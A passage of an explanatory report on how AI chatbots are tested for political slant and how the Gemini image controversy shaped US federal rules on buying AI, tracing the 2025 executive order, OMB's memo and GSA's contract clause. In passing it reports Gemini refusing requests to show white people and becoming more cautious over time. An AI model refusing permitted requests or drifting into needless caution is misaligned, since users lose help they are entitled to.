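The Washington Post adapted the same questions for a test of newer models in June 2026. It asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and a reporter judged whether each one gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post repeated every question five times to check for consistency (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* listed figures for the other models. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic, which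 makes the chatbot Claude, objected that people rarely use its products this way and that Claude normally has more room for context.

Both companies had published their own tests in late 2025, with more favorable results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political framings of each topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another OpenAI model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, such as expressing personal opinions or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

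Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite sides, and a Claude model judged whether the tested model helped equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, slightly above Anthropic's models, and Meta's Llama 4 scored lowest, at 66%.

The results for five developers show how much depends on the test:

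| Developer | User ratings, 2025 | Anthropic's test, 2025: even-handed | The Post's test, 2026: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 80% |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 40% |
| Anthropic | Not reported separately | Opus 4.1: 95% | Opus 4.8: 43% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | Not tested | V4 Pro: 70% |
| Google | Close to neutral | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% |

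The results differ partly because the tests used different versions of the models and partly because they measure different things. A chatbot can do well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for both parties on request, and still choose a side when it has 30 words to answer a direct question. OpenAI's figure that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias covers all its traffic. Most conversations are not about politics, so the figure is little help in judging how biased ChatGPT's political answers are.

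The results also depend on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was a bland reply that avoided the task, while Claude marked such pairs down. AI graders may also have their own political slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and argued that a single left-right scale is not enough.

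Asking people avoids that problem but measures their perceptions. Hall acknowledged that an answer can seem neutral and still be wrong. There is also no agreed standard of neutrality. Some scholars told the Post that a middle position is itself political and tends to favor the stronger side.

These tests cannot show what caused the 2024 images. They measured the text of later models, whereas the images came from a separate image model and the instructions added to users' requests. Gemini's text is now among the least slanted, but that is little evidence of how Google tuned its image generator in 2024. The tests also cannot show why an answer leans left. The slant may come from the text a model learned from, the workers who rated its answers during training, or the company's instructions.

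Musk's Grok is the main counterexample to the idea that progressive staff explain progressive chatbots. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test. On trans rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's own, and The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately adjusted it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that seven chatbots had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one clear exception. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI in which Grok's biased answers leaned mostly right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left.

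Owners can therefore steer a model in either direction, and critics of Google cannot treat this as a habit of progressive companies alone. But steering has limits, since Grok still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones in the Post's test. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "Christian values and conservative principles", did so by a ratio of 12 to 1.

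## How the images entered US rules on buying AI

The Gemini images became part of federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet standards of truthfulness and political neutrality, and it gives the images as its first example of AI that fails them. But by October 2026, the main contract clause implementing the order no longer explicitly banned ideological bias. It is also doubtful whether the rules would have covered the images, since they came from an image model, not an LLM.

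### From Congress to the White House

House Republicans acted first. Jordan asked Alphabet for documents on Gemini's content rules in early 2024 and widened the inquiry a year later. The House Judiciary Committee lists a subpoena to Alphabet dated 6 March 2025 and letters to AI companies dated 13 March. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that the letters went to 16 companies, including Alphabet. The letters asked for communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. Jordan wanted to know whether officials had pressed the companies to censor, whereas most critics of the images had blamed Google's own staff.

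Vice President JD Vance raised the complaint at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "AI must remain free from ideological bias," he said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), as the third of his four main points. Later in the speech he recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as Black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. His second point was that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry, so the administration needed a way to act against bias without regulating chatbots in general, and federal purchasing offered one.

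David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, had criticized Gemini since the images appeared. When Trump signed the order, Sacks wrote on X that he had recommended Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for campaigns against DEI, as the person to define "woke".

### The order's account of the images

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), says that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, the same three subjects as in the viral @EndWokeness images. It does not name Google. The order also cites a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people in images, and another that objected to "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It attributes these examples to other models or leaves the model unclear, but users had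 reported similar answers from Gemini in February 2024.

According to the order, the first model changed the historical figures because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google said its tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range of people made no sense. In both accounts Google wanted diverse pictures, but only the order suggests that Google knowingly put diversity ahead of accuracy, and it gives no evidence for this. The word "trained" may also be wrong, because Google reportedly made the pictures diverse by rewriting users' requests after the model had been trained.

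The order's definition of DEI in AI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, this covers showing varied people for a request such as "a teacher", a goal Google still defended after it apologized for the historical pictures. The order's supporters therefore disagree with Google about the goal itself, and better tuning would have fixed only part of the problem for them.

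### What the order requires

The order sets out two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** An LLM must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** An LLM must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

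The exception at the end greatly weakens the neutrality principle, because a company can comply by disclosing its judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt, the model's specifications or the results of its own evaluations. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. Disclosure does not excuse a breach of the truth-seeking principle.

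The order enforces the principles through contracts. Each new federal contract for an LLM must require compliance with them, and agencies must revise existing contracts to match where practical. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for taking the system out of service. The order creates no fines and does not apply to chatbots sold to the public.

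### The budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 as memo M-26-04. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vought, OMB's director, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report AI answers that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

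Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the product
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to send feedback about answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters, red-teaming and the results of bias tests. Vought gives the example of asking about political topics in matched pairs, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. Agencies should also label the required information as "material" to payment, which makes it easier to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a fault.

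The memo is not binding for national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. It also allows the importance of each principle to depend on context. Vought noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarizes cyberattacks.

### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the government uses, so its contract wording affects many AI vendors. It published a draft clause in March 2026 and a revised draft in June. The final version was published at the end of September and took effect on 19 October.

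GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. It required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles and barred AI systems from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

GSA published the June draft for comment as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It was narrower in scope but stricter about bias. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) pointed out that vendors now had to "ensure" compliance, with no allowance for reasonable effort. The draft no longer named DEI, but it listed places where a vendor must not embed ideological judgments, including the choice of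 training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. Lawyers disagreed about whether it still banned refusals. Pullin and colleagues thought GSA had removed the ban, while *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) listed it among the provisions that stayed.

GSA then weakened its requirements. The final clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It instead requires "reasonable efforts" to build and configure an LLM that answers factual questions, puts accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty. The order and the March draft both call for "historical accuracy". The final clause requires only "accuracy", which still covers history but no longer singles out historical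 errors like those in Gemini's images.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems of all kinds | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Products the government buys in which an LLM is a material feature |
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" on factual answers |
| Ban on ideological judgments | Yes, naming DEI | Yes, without naming DEI | Removed |
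| Tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage to be set in each contract | 25% of the affected order |

The government kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend an LLM at any time. Vendors must still report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers more biased or less truthful. The limit on decommissioning costs applies to each task or delivery order, so if the government terminates a $2 million order for cause, the vendor would owe at most $500,000.

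The executive order still requires agencies to write the principles into their contracts, and the clause does not replace it. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

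The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. In a memo dated 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded the armed services that they must comply with the White House directives. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memo: one for choosing what a vendor must disclose, one for inviting bids and one for the contract. Officials can adapt each template to the risk of the purchase. A company may therefore face an explicit neutrality requirement when selling to the Pentagon and a looser duty when selling through GSA.

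### Would the rules have caught the 2024 images?

None of these rules covers the free consumer product that produced the disputed images. But suppose an agency had bought Gemini in February 2024 under the rules of late 2026, and an official had asked it for a portrait of a Founding Father.

The order might not apply to the picture, because it defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", and Imagen 2 generated images. The order leaves other kinds of model to each agency's discretion. Under Vought's memo, an agency buying an image tool should use the guidance "where practicable" when it decides what documents to request.

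The agency would have a better argument about the chatbot that passed the request to Imagen 2, because the chatbot was an LLM. If it added diversity to the request, as Platformer reported, the fault began in text the LLM wrote. Gemini's refusals to show white people would be even easier to bring under the order, because the chatbot gave them as written replies. GSA's final clause explicitly covers chatbots, but its accuracy requirement applies to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis", and lawyers could dispute whether a request for a portrait qualifies.

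Next, the agency would have to show a breach. The neutrality principle bans only intentional judgments. Google intentionally varied the people in its pictures and did not show users the instruction behind this. Both facts would probably count against it under the order's broad definition of DEI. If Google had published the instruction, the same pictures might have satisfied this principle. The agency would then have to rely on the truth-seeking principle, under which it could cite plainly inaccurate pictures such as a Founding Father in a Native American headdress.

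The required documents would probably not have revealed the fault before the purchase. A model card summarizes training and known risks and need not quote an instruction about diversity. The additional disclosures might have revealed it if the agency had asked for system prompts and Google had included the one that governed images. Testing would have been more reliable, since a few requests for historical figures could have exposed the problem, but a benchmark of written political questions would not have exposed it. The seven-day notice might have helped with the refusals, because Google later admitted that the model had become more cautious over time.

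Google would probably have paid nothing, because the order gives a vendor time to correct a fault before the agency can charge it for decommissioning, and Google paused images of people within days of the first complaints. The rules would have given an agency some chance of finding the fault, and a strong position if Google had refused to act, but they would not have clearly prohibited the images.

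### Arguments over the rules

Supporters argue that taxpayers should not pay for answers that a developer has distorted for political reasons. They say the government sets quality standards for everything else it buys, and that accuracy is an obvious one for a tool officials use to find information. The order is also framed as limited. It states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market, so companies can still sell the public any chatbot they like.

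In practice, the order may also affect models sold to the public. It covers how a company develops an LLM, and a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone. A vendor can reduce this effect by using separate instructions for its government version, or by disclosing its choices instead of changing them.

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, argued that the order was unconstitutional because it used federal contracts to pressure companies over what they let their chatbots say. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, saw it as viewpoint discrimination, or favoring some opinions over others. He pointed out that the government had just signed a contract for Musk's Grok, soon after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If officials enforced neutrality only against left-leaning models, that would be strong evidence for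 his view.

The usual reply is that the government may choose what it buys. US courts give it wide freedom to do so but have limited its power to control what recipients of public money say elsewhere. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A challenge to the AI rules would therefore be stronger if an agency penalized a company for its consumer chatbot than if it rejected a poor product. GSA's final clause, which concerns products the government buys and no longer bans ideological judgments, is probably easier to defend than the June draft.

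Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who formerly led Twitter's work on ethical machine learning, also criticized the standard, questioning whether any model can be neutral when people disagree about what neutrality is. An agency can recognize a false picture of a Founding Father without settling what neutrality means, but it has to settle that to grade answers on abortion or taxes. Published tests of political slant give very different results for the same companies.

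Businesses made a more practical version of this complaint. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the March draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Some state laws encourage companies to test AI for bias against demographic groups, and the law firm feared that officials might treat those tests as ideological. GSA could also run its own tests without revealing the questions, so a vendor might not know what it had to pass.

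The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). It objected to being held responsible for other companies' models, which it did not control. A coalition of contractors told GSA that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This is a strong objection to a duty to "ensure" neutrality, because a reseller often cannot see a model's training data, let alone change it. The change to "reasonable efforts" largely addresses this objection.

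GSA removed most of the references to the principles, but vendors must still provide documents related to them on request. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She told Will, in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse, but said an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

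Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, criticized the OMB memo as too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate their own products and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The memo could be both too vague and too lenient. A vague rule can make cautious vendors change harmless answers, and vendors that evaluate their own products can overlook serious faults.

### Federal purchases of Gemini

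The administration condemned the images but still accepted Google as a supplier. In August 2025, a month after Trump signed the order, GSA announced an agreement that offered agencies a version called Gemini for Government for less than 50 cents per agency. In December the Pentagon made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff. Both decisions came before OMB issued its memo, so they do not show that Gemini passed a test of neutrality.

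Anthropic fared worse. In February 2026 Trump called it "woke" in a dispute over limits on the military's use of its models, though the complaint had little to do with slanted answers. GSA published its draft AI clause in March, soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".
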